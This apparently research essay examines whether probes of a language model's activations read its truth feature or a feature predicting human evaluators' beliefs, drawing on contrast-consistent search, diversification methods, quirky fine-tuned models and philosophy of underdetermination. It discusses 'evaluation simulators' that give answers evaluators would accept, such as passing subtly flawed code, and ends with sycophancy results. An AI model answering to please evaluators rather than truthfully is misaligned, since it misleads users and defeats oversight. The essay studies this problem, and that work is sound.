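# Truth features and human-belief features: where the comparison with ordinary underspecification fails

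## The truth feature, the belief feature and the choice between them

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, then usually adjust it so that people rate its answers highly. Neither kind of training rewards truth as such, so the model can repeat common misconceptions from the writing it imitates or give false answers that raters fail to catch. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that bigger models alone will probably not fix this, because the problem is what the training rewards, not what the model can do.

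Research on *eliciting latent knowledge* looks past a model's output to its internal computations. These may represent whether a statement is true even when the model's text is false, and a researcher who could find that representation could read it directly. But the same model may also represent whether people would believe the statement, and for most statements the two representations agree, which complicates all of this research.

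### Activations, features and probes

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The model turns each token in the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of computations called layers. At every layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network transforms each list. The last token's numbers at the last layer determine the prediction, which in a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*.

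A *feature* is a quantity that a model computes internally and that someone can read from its activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a feature. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Its weights define a direction in activation space, which for a truth probe has "true" at one end and "false" at the other. The probe's only input is the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

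A probe can be accurate without finding anything the model relies on. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require more than accuracy before they call an internal representation belief-like. One of their other requirements is that the model uses the representation to produce its output. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that a probe can learn the task itself, and so reveal little about what the activations encode.

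The *truth feature* is the model's own best estimate of whether a statement is true, and it can be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as *truthful* if it matches the world, and as *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the model's own picture of the world, given what the model observes. For example, suppose a system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to answer a question about sunshine. If the sun happened to shine on a cold, wet day, "no sunshine" may be an honest answer, but it is false. Reading out the truth feature gives honest answers, and how many of them are also truthful depends on how good the model's estimates are. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide once the system is capable enough.

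The estimate can also shift during a conversation. *Not One Belief* fits a probe on the first turn, freezes it and tracks its readings after the user speaks again. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the readings moved with the answer the model kept. So a truth feature is an estimate based on everything in the context so far, and a reading from one conversation may not hold in the next.

The *belief feature* is the model's prediction of whether an informed human would judge the statement true. A model would have reason to compute this because people wrote the text it learned from, and a writer's beliefs help predict what they write next. Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for a system that answers from this kind of prediction, giving the answer its evaluator would judge correct instead of its own best guess. The *disputed inputs* are those on which the truth feature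 and the belief feature give different answers. On all other inputs the two features agree, so it doesn't matter which one a probe has found.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements that people have labeled true or false. This stops working when people cannot tell which statements are true. *Unsupervised elicitation* means getting a model's best answers without external labels, and the best-known attempt at it remains contrast-consistent search (CCS), proposed by Burns and colleagues.

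The method starts from yes/no questions. A researcher writes each question out twice, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Together these form a *contrast pair*, and exactly one member of it is true. The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations, which differ in two obvious ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, the researcher subtracts from each "Yes" text the average over all "Yes" texts, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns each member a number between 0 and 1, written $p(x^+)$ for the "Yes" text and $p(x^-)$ for the "No" text, and training adjusts the probe to make the following sum small, averaged over all pairs:

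$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence term on the right pushes the smaller of the two numbers towards zero. The formula needs no labels because "yes" and "no" cannot both be right. But the formula doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation scored better, and sketched a way to choose it without labels by looking at conjunctions.

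Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with the outputs balanced between the two answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe with access to the labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt opened with a string of wrongly answered questions, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS had evidently found something other than the model's next answer. But the tests used questions that people answer well, such as the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, so they could not separate the truth from what people believe to be true.

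The formula cannot separate the truth feature from the belief feature either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes/no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Take a property $h$ that equals 1 or 0 for each question, and let the probe output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The bracket becomes $h - (1 - (1 - h))$, which is zero, and the smaller of $h$ and $1 - h$ is also zero. Either feature can serve as $h$ equally well. Which property a trained probe learns depends on what stands out in the activations.

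Farquhar and colleagues showed this happening. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews together with the verdict of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everybody copies, but her verdicts were random. The label-free probes predicted Alice's verdict but not whether the review was favourable. The researchers acknowledge that a probe could produce this result by detecting whether the word in Alice's verdict matched the word in the answer. A variant is harder to explain that way because Alice gave no verdict on the question being tested. The prompt established only that she answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave her wrong answer for companies. Other label-free methods mostly gave the right one.

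Later methods have not removed the difficulty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, along with methods that train on labelled easy questions with the aim of generalizing to hard ones. All but one family of methods sorted a set of political statements more by political leaning than by correctness, even though the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. No method was reliable across the tests. Combining label-free training with easy labels helped only partly, as did pooling many probes. The paper lists human beliefs among the features that may stand out more than truth, but its experiments use stand-ins for them, such as a character's agreement. The model in these tests has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

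### Burns's plan: list the candidates, then choose

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, acknowledged this problem in 2022 when he sketched how the method might scale to models that know more than people do. He wrote that in such a model CCS might well find "what a human would say" instead of the model's own view. He therefore proposed not relying on a single search to find the right feature.

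The plan rests on several conjectures. The first is that a model will consistently compute only a few *truth-like* features, meaning features that behave logically as truth does. Whether a statement is true and whether a person would think it true are both useful for predicting text in general, but whether Bill Gates in particular would think it true rarely is. If so, a researcher can list all the truth-like features, for example by finding one with a low CCS score, searching for another low-scoring feature that does not correlate with it, and repeating this until none are left. The plan also assumes that one of the listed features will be the model's own view, which the researcher must then identify.

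That last step needs very little information. One bit, the answer to a yes/no question, is enough to choose between two candidates, and $k$ bits are enough for $2^k$. Burns guessed that between 1 and 3 bits would remain, which corresponds to two to eight features. He did not think that even 10 bits, or 1,024 features, would be very different. He hoped to get these bits without labels too, by testing how confident each feature's predictions are on questions that no person can answer.

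Farquhar and colleagues dispute the first conjecture. They argue that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and that the model has room for a great many features. This seems right, but it is a bigger problem for listing the candidate features than for choosing between them. A long list is hard to complete, and a researcher who misses the right feature cannot choose it afterwards. Choosing from a complete list still takes few facts, since each yes/no fact that half of the remaining candidates get wrong cuts the list in half. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report that posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, was less worried about rival features, provided that the truth has a very simple representation inside the model.

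Burns also guessed that the truth-like features in the models of his day corresponded very roughly to "what a human would say is true". He thought those models had no separate feature for the model's own view, and that one would come with superhuman models. If so, experiments at the time could not test the choice between the two features, because the models had only one.

Some later results count against the guess, at least for newer models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that uses no labels and searches for a set of answers that the model can predict from one another. On one task, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, models with only pretraining far outperform people, and prompts with weak human labels failed to bring out all of that ability. This is hard to reconcile with a model that holds only human judgement, but the result concerns the model's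 answers and doesn't locate a feature. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looks at activations and finds that a probe for what people of a given era believed is almost at right angles to the truth probe. However, an era's beliefs are not the judgement of an informed person today, and truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. Models seem able to hold a feature for somebody's beliefs separate from a feature for truth, but nobody has settled whether they hold separate features for truth and for an informed person's judgement on questions that informed people get wrong.

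### Can a few labels make the choice?

Suppose a researcher has found both a truth feature and a belief feature. Machine learning has a routine way to choose between such candidates. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the ground fit the photographs equally well. They also do equally well on further photographs from the same source. This is an example of *underspecification*, in which a training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One remedy is *diversification*, training several predictors that all fit the labeled data but disagree on unlabeled data. Somebody then labels a few photographs of cows on a beach and rejects the classifier that relies on the ground, because it gets them wrong.

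Burns's plan is closely similar. He too wants a list of candidates that fit equally well, then a few bits to choose among them. The obvious source for the bits is a small number of *trusted labels*, which are true/false answers from the most careful human judgement available. Such labels are scarce because each one may take an expert hours, but a handful ought to be enough if only one to three bits are missing. Can trusted labels supply those bits, as they do for the cows?

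In a worked example, expert reviewers judge the statement "this snippet is sound" for 1,000 snippets of computer code, 500 sound and 500 flawed. They pass every sound snippet, catch 450 of the flawed ones and miss the other 50. The truth feature is right on all 1,000 snippets, and the belief feature predicts the reviewers' verdicts exactly.

| Snippets | Number | Truth feature | Belief feature |
|---|---|---|---|
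| Sound | 500 | sound | sound |
| Flawed, reviewers catch the flaw | 450 | flawed | flawed |
| Flawed, reviewers miss the flaw | 50 | flawed | sound |

The two features agree on 950 of the 1,000 snippets, so the belief feature is 95% accurate. On the other 50, the belief feature passes flawed code that the truth feature rejects. These are exactly the flawed snippets that the experts miss, and they make up one in eleven of the 550 snippets that the belief feature passes.

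Real features would be messier, but the example gives the model a perfect truth feature so that a wrong choice can't be due to the model's ignorance. Friedl and colleagues use a very similar case, in which a system learns from a human engineer's verdicts to predict whether code is correct and is then given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. They point out that even if every verdict in training was correct, the training doesn't determine whether the system has learned to predict correctness or the engineer's verdicts. One bit would be enough to decide between the two candidates, but only a label on one of the 50 disputed snippets could provide it.

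## How interchangeable models and interchangeable theories are told apart

Choosing between candidates that fit the evidence equally well is an old problem. In machine learning, the candidates are trained models with the same test score, and researchers have a method for choosing among them that often works. In the philosophy of science, they are theories that predict the same observations, and philosophers disagree about how often the evidence leaves no way to choose. The assumptions behind the machine learning method matter here because it is the obvious way to choose between a truth feature and a belief feature.

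### Models that differ only in their random seed

The usual definition of underspecification in machine learning comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline, in their definition, consists of a type of model, a set of training data and a test on held-out examples from the same source. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of predictors that the model type can express, and let $R_P(f)$ be the average error of a predictor $f$ on data from the training source $P$. The pipeline searches for a predictor with a low $R_P$, and it is underspecified if it could return many predictors whose $R_P$ is about equally low, a set written $\mathcal{F}^*$. The pipeline measures only $R_P$, so its choice within $\mathcal{F}^*$ is arbitrary, and it can return a predictor that fails on other data even when $\mathcal{F}^*$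 contains one that does not.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak almost everybody is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine the difference $\beta - 1/D$ but neither number separately. For example, a growth rate of 0.2 a day fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ equally well. In the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the ten-day case and under 5% in the two-day case. Epidemiologists address this by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

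In the larger experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that was then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance events in training such as the starting weights. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which use specially chosen inputs to probe one aspect of a model's behaviour. Several used heavily corrupted versions of the ordinary test photographs.

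| Test photographs | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The evidence for underspecification is the spread in accuracy between copies, which was more than twenty times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its score on corrupted ones, so nobody could have used the held-out test to pick the copies that do well on pixelated photographs. The fall in accuracy shows only that corrupted photographs are harder.

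A second experiment used ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal images. They too differed only in a random seed, this time in the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller sample of those images would not easily explain the difference. The researchers looked closely at two of the models. The probabilities these two gave matched the true rates of disease about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but the two models behaved clearly differently on the unfamiliar one.

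D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which using a misleading cue improves predictions on the training data, so every copy of the model should pick up the same defect. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image did not show, so a predictor that ignored the ink would have scored worse. In underspecification, a good predictor scores as well as a bad one, because the data lack the examples that would separate them. Choosing more carefully among the high scorers can therefore fix underspecification but not structural failure. The ink marks are also a trace of human judgement, so they resemble the belief feature more closely than grass does.

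The networks in these experiments are small and old by current standards, but later work has found the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech-recognition system that differ only in their seed. Their word error rates differ by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from a familiar source, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The run that scores best on the familiar source scores worst on the different collection.

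Some evidence from language models goes in the other direction. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differ between models trained with different seeds. Late in training, larger models converged again faster, while the smaller ones never did. Scale may therefore remove some of the arbitrariness. But this result is an average over all tokens, and agreement was less reliable on infrequent tokens than on frequent ones. High average agreement is weak evidence of agreement on a small set of unusual inputs, such as flawed code that experts approve.

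### Diversify, then label the disagreements

Training with new seeds can reveal that a pipeline is underspecified, but not which of the resulting models to use. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude more generally in *Predicting is not Understanding* that accuracy on data from the training source cannot identify the predictor that will do best elsewhere without further assumptions. The extra information might be labeled examples from the new setting or an expert's knowledge of the task.

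The cows and camels come from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, who proposed a method called DivDis that gets by with very little extra information. It needs labeled *source data*, here the original photographs, and unlabeled *target data*, in which animals and backgrounds also occur in the other combinations. The method begins from the set of near-optimal predictors,

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid L_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

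where $L_p(f)$ is the average error of $f$ on data from the source and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. A classifier that recognizes the animal belongs to this set and so does one that recognizes the ground. The set is far too large to search, so Lee and colleagues compare its members only by their answers on the target data. Two predictors that give the same answers on every target photograph count as one.

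The next step is to train a few members of the set that differ as much as possible. DivDis uses one neural network with several *heads*, which are separate output layers on top of shared internal layers. Training minimizes the sum

$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i),$$

in which $f_i$ is the $i$-th head, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the researcher sets. $L_{\text{source}}$ is a head's error on the labeled source data, so every head has to get those photographs right. $L_{\text{reg}}$ discourages a head from calling nearly every target photograph a cow, by keeping its proportion of "cow" answers near an expected value.

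The heads come apart because of $L_{\text{MI}}$, the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the target data. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of photographs on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each head alone. Take 100 target photographs, 25 for each combination of animal and ground. If both heads respond to the ground, they answer "cow" together on 50 photographs and "camel" together on the other 50. One head's answer then settles the other's, and the mutual information is one bit. If one head responds to the animal and the other to the ground, each of the four pairs of answers occurs 25 times. One answer reveals nothing about the other, so the mutual information is zero.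 Training therefore pushes the heads towards different cues.

Simply penalizing agreement would not do this reliably, because a head could fit the source data, respond to the same cue as the other head, and still give the opposite answer on every target photograph. DivDis penalizes such a pair because each answer determines the other, so the mutual information is again one bit.

To choose a head, Lee and colleagues then rank the target photographs by how much the heads disagree, ask a person to label the few at the top, and keep the head that gets the most right. A cow on sand ranks near the top and a cow on grass near the bottom.

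Labeling photographs at random also works, but it takes more labels because the heads agree on many of the photographs, and the number needed rises quickly when disagreements are rare. In the code example, the truth feature and the belief feature differ on one snippet in twenty, so a researcher would have to draw about 60 snippets at random for a 95% chance of including at least one disputed snippet. Ranking by disagreement would find one immediately, although the reviewer's label is no help if the reviewer has missed the flaw.

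A person can also choose a head without any labels from the target data. A heat map can show which part of a photograph most influences each head, and the person can keep the one that responds to the animal. This works only if the person can see where the animal is, and a list of activations has no region that a person can recognize as the truth.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In their hardest version, every waterbird in the source data was on water and every landbird on land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 7.0%, far below the 50% of random guessing, as one would expect of a classifier that relies mostly on the background. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels, reached 82.4%. In tests of this kind, it did better with 4 labels than two ordinary retraining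 methods did with 128. On an artificial task that joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, one label was enough to select the better head.

These labels helped only because the candidates included a good one. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and used the same labeling step to choose between them, accuracy on the worst combination was 36.0%.

The gains were smaller on a cue that had arisen naturally in medical data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. The relevant test is on patients who have no drain yet. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, DivDis raised the score for this group from 0.717 to 0.737, an improvement that left the problem unsolved.

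Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, later varied how often the wrong cue gave the right answer on the unlabeled data. DivDis did best when this happened half the time, which is what chance would produce with two equally common answers. D-BAT, a competing method that rewards plain disagreement, did best when the wrong cue was always wrong. Outside the setting where it did best, either method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. As the wrong cue came to be right nearly all the time, the accuracy of both fell to chance, because the data no longer distinguished the two cues. In the code example, the belief feature is right on 95% of the snippets.

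Benoit and colleagues also found that training more heads did not help. They prove that for $n$ unlabeled inputs there can be $2n - 1$ predictors that all do no better than guessing, even though no two agree on more than half of the inputs, so diversity alone guarantees very little. The good results depended on the type of network and its earlier training, and using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered performance by up to 20 points. Their experiments assume that the best head is always chosen at the end, so these losses all occur before anybody labels a disputed input.

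### Three conditions for the repair

DivDis works for cows and camels because of three facts about the grass.

Cows and camels can each stand on grass or sand, so in a suitable set of new photographs, knowing the animal doesn't help predict the ground. This independence lets a penalty on mutual information separate the two cues. The penalty has an obvious problem with a belief feature, which matches the truth wherever people judge correctly.

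Photographs of cows on sand are missing only because nobody took any, so a researcher who needs them can go and take some. The eye clinic can likewise photograph patients with the new camera and compare the models' answers with a careful diagnosis. Collecting more data works well when the gap is an accident of sampling, as in these two cases, but it helps little when whatever caused the gap also makes the two candidates hard to tell apart. This happens with hidden flaws, which people cannot label correctly because they cannot see them.

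The person who labels the photographs can easily recognize a cow without relying on the grass, so a cow on a beach is correctly labeled "cow" even though the background suggests a camel. If the labeler had learned about animals from the same photographs and also went by the ground, the label would be "camel", and the selection step would keep the wrong head. Lee and colleagues don't need to discuss this possibility, because their labels come from benchmark datasets with known answers. It is the central difficulty for the belief feature, which predicts what the labeler will answer.

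These conditions can fail separately. Two strongly related cues may still be easy to separate if a reliable person labels the few cases where they disagree. Separation may be impossible even for independent cues if everyone who could label such cases uses the wrong cue.

### Theories that make the same predictions

Philosophers of science call the corresponding problem *underdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but allows several combinations, such as one orange with eight apples or two oranges with six apples. Looking in the bag would show which one is right. This kind of underdetermination is *transient* because it lasts only until more evidence arrives. The *permanent* kind, if it exists, would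 survive all possible evidence.

The best-known candidate for the permanent kind comes from Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at absolute rest. Suppose instead that everything in it moves at the same constant velocity $v$, so that a body at position $x(t)$ is really at $x(t) + vt$. The distances between bodies stay the same because every body shifts by the same amount, and accelerations stay the same because the acceleration of $vt$ is zero. Newton's laws of motion and gravity depend only on accelerations and distances, so they predict the same observations for every value of $v$. Theories that differ only in the value of $v$ are therefore *empirically equivalent*, and no observation made from inside the universe could favour one over another.

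Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991. Teaching notes titled *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020) set out the two claims at issue, that every successful theory has empirically equivalent rivals and that no conceivable evidence can settle the choice between theories. Traditionally, two theories are empirically equivalent if they have the same observable consequences. Laudan and Leplin object that nobody can draw up a final list of these consequences, because what counts as observable changes with instruments. A theory also yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as how a telescope works, and scientists revise those too. Theories that are equivalent today may therefore make different predictions later.

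In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists who held that light consists of particles expected it to travel faster in water than in air, and those who held that it consists of waves expected the opposite. The choice between the theories stayed open until Foucault built an apparatus that could compare the speeds and found that light travels faster in air, as the wave theory predicted.

Laudan and Leplin also deny that theories with the same observable consequences must be equally well supported. A theory can gain support from a more general theory that implies it but not its rival. Others appeal to simplicity or explanatory power, which philosophers call *theoretical virtues*. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, defends using them to resolve cases from scientific practice. The usual objection is that simplicity may make a theory more convenient without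 making it more likely to be true.

Defenders of underdetermination can answer with a method for constructing a rival to any theory $T$. The rival is the claim that $T$ is false but everything observable happens as if $T$ were true. No observation can count against this rival without also counting against $T$. Better instruments don't help, because the rival makes the same predictions as $T$ about what they will show.

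Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks "as if" rivals are a distraction. He separates serious rivals, which offer a different account of how nature works, from artificial ones that anybody can manufacture from any theory. An "as if" rival offers no account of its own. It revives Descartes's suspicion that a demon is producing all our experiences, and so raises a doubt about knowledge in general, with no special bearing on atoms or planets. In *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford (2023) also argues that treating a list of a theory's observable consequences as a rival to that theory changes the subject, because everybody already knew that one can believe the observable part of a theory and withhold belief from the rest.

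Stanford takes more seriously the possibility that there are good theories nobody has thought of yet. John Stuart Mill had the same worry in the nineteenth century, when he guessed that a thousand more hypotheses might fit the known facts equally well. The problem here is listing all the candidates, and a search of a model's activations has the same problem because it might miss some truth-like features.

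### Two differences between features and theories

The belief feature resembles an "as if" rival to the truth feature, but the comparison fails in two places. The truth feature estimates whether a snippet of code is sound, and the belief feature predicts whether the snippet will look sound to an informed reviewer. A similar pair can be constructed for any statement. Because the comparison fails, it would be wrong to dismiss the belief feature as a philosopher's invention or to conclude that nothing could ever separate it from the truth feature. Those would be a researcher's only options if the comparison were exact.

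In the code example, the two features give different answers on 50 of the 1,000 snippets, whereas van Fraassen's theories do not differ on any observation. A researcher who has found both features can identify those 50 by running both features on all the snippets, without labels and without knowing which feature is which. Each disagreement is also about an ordinary fact, whether the code has a flaw, and a flaw may one day make a program crash. So the underdetermination is transient in principle, like the dispute about light.

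How soon the truth feature and the belief feature can be told apart depends on what counts as evidence. If only the reviewers' verdicts counted, the belief feature would fit all the evidence, and no further verdicts from the same reviewers could count against it. Relative to that evidence, it behaves just like an "as if" rival. Laudan and Leplin's reply applies more strongly here than to absolute rest, because new ways of testing code are much easier to imagine than a way of detecting the motion of the whole universe.

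The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that Foucault's result showed only that at least one of the assumptions behind the particle theory's prediction was false, not which one. Similarly, when a feature's output conflicts with a label, either the feature or the labeler may be wrong.

The other difference is that both features may exist inside the model. At most one of van Fraassen's theories is true, since the universe cannot be both at rest and in motion. But the truth feature can accurately represent the code while the belief feature accurately represents what the reviewers believe about it. The researcher therefore doesn't need to decide which feature is correct, only to find out which one the probe reads.

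So Stanford's dismissal of artificial rivals doesn't help here. A physicist can ignore an "as if" theory without affecting the next experiment, but a researcher who ignores the belief feature may end up with a probe that reads it, and will then make the reviewers' mistakes. Simplicity also matters differently. The dispute about theories is whether simplicity is a sign of truth, while simplicity matters for features because training may find a simple one more easily, and experiments can address whether it does.

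If the model does have both features, researchers can also get evidence that van Fraassen's physicist lacks. They can examine how the model computes each feature, or change the feature and see how the output changes. If a feature depends on information about who will read the answer, for instance, that would be some reason to suspect that it predicts a reader's opinion. The physicist can't find the value of $v$ by studying Newton's equations.

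## Why the belief feature is not an independent rival

To predict whether a competent reviewer will pass a piece of code, a model has to work out much of what the reviewer would. If the code has an obvious flaw, the surest way to predict a rejection is to notice the flaw. The belief feature predicts the judgement of people who try to get the truth right and usually do, so its answers usually match the truth. Cows and grass are not connected in this way, since a classifier can recognize grass without any information about cows. A researcher who treats the truth and belief features as separate cues, like cows and grass, will search for them in the wrong way.

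### Three ways the features could be connected

Let $t(x)$ be the truth feature's answer on a snippet $x$, with 1 for sound and 0 for flawed, and let $b(x)$ be the belief feature's answer. Suppose the model computes belief from truth:

$$b(x) = g\big(t(x),\, v(x),\, m(x)\big),$$

where $v(x)$ describes what the reviewer can see and $m(x)$ the mistakes that reviewers typically make. In the simplest version, $v(x)$ is 1 if the reviewer can see whatever settles the question and 0 if not, and $m(x)$ is the answer a reviewer gives without seeing it:

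$$b(x) = v(x)\,t(x) + (1 - v(x))\,m(x).$$

Reviewers who find no flaw pass the code, so $m(x) = 1$. If they catch a flaw, $v = 1$ and $t = 0$, so $b = 0$. If they miss a flaw, $v = 0$, so $b = 1$. A sound snippet gets $b = 1$ whether $v$ is 0 or 1. These values of $b$ match the belief feature's answers on all 1,000 snippets in the code example.

*AutoToM* (2025) applies nearly the same rule to characters in stories. One of its prompts tells a language model to assume that a character's belief probably matches a change if the character perceives it, and probably doesn't otherwise. But researchers wrote that rule, so it isn't evidence of what a model computes when it isn't given one.

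This arrangement can be called *truth first*. In an *opinion first* arrangement, the truth feature is a corrected copy of the belief feature. A model learns from human writing, so it may start from what people would say and correct it where it has learned that people go wrong. For example, it would first predict that reviewers will pass a snippet, then change the answer to "flawed" if it detects the kind of flaw they overlook. In a *shared evidence* arrangement, the model computes each feature separately from the code, and the two mostly agree because both are based on the same evidence.

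All three arrangements can produce the same answers, so comparing answers cannot show which one a model uses. A model may also use different arrangements for different subjects. The easiest way to predict a careful person's answer to a multiplication is to do the multiplication, which favours the truth-first arrangement. For the date of an obscure battle, the model has little evidence except what people have written, so the opinion-first arrangement seems more natural.

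The order of the layers gives partial evidence about whether one feature is an input to another. A layer can only use what earlier layers have computed, so a feature that the model first computes at layer 20 cannot be an input to anything at layer 10. But a feature that appears early is not necessarily an input to one that appears later.

### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models that have a correct answer available while giving a wrong one. They took eight open models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition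 set, Bob adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so for him 31 + 25 is 66. In another set, he counts a city as northern if it lies east of Greenwich, which puts Sydney in the northern hemisphere.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. On Bob's prompts, the two differ. Probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer.

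To measure this, Mallen and colleagues used the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe scored 0.79 on average. A probe trained to predict Bob's labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of the gap that the best probe recovered is

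$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76,$$

which Mallen and colleagues give as 75%, from unrounded scores. On questions that were no harder than the training questions, the figure was 89%.

The later layers still contain the correct answer. When the researchers trained a probe on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it scored 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. So the last layer contains both the correct answer and the answer the model will give, and a probe trained on prompts where the two are the same may pick up either. Researchers face the same ambiguity with the truth feature and the belief feature.

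Some of the prompts ask what Bob thinks, such as whether he thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere. The model then predicts Bob's belief, but a probe can still read the truth. Bob's addition rule starts from the true sum, so the model may compute the truth first and derive his answer from it. His rule for cities needs only the longitude, so there the model may work out both the truth and his answer from the same evidence. In the hardest test, the best type of probe recovered 81% of the gap on addition and 92% on hemispheres. We can therefore learn little about how the model computed Bob's answer from being able to read the truth.

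Bob is also a poor substitute for an informed reviewer. Any informed person would give Alice's answers, so a probe that recovers them could be reading the belief feature. Mallen and colleagues used questions that informed people can answer because researchers have no answer key for scoring a probe on questions that experts get wrong.

### Where a user's opinion takes effect

*Sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong, is a less artificial case. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions preceded by a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time.

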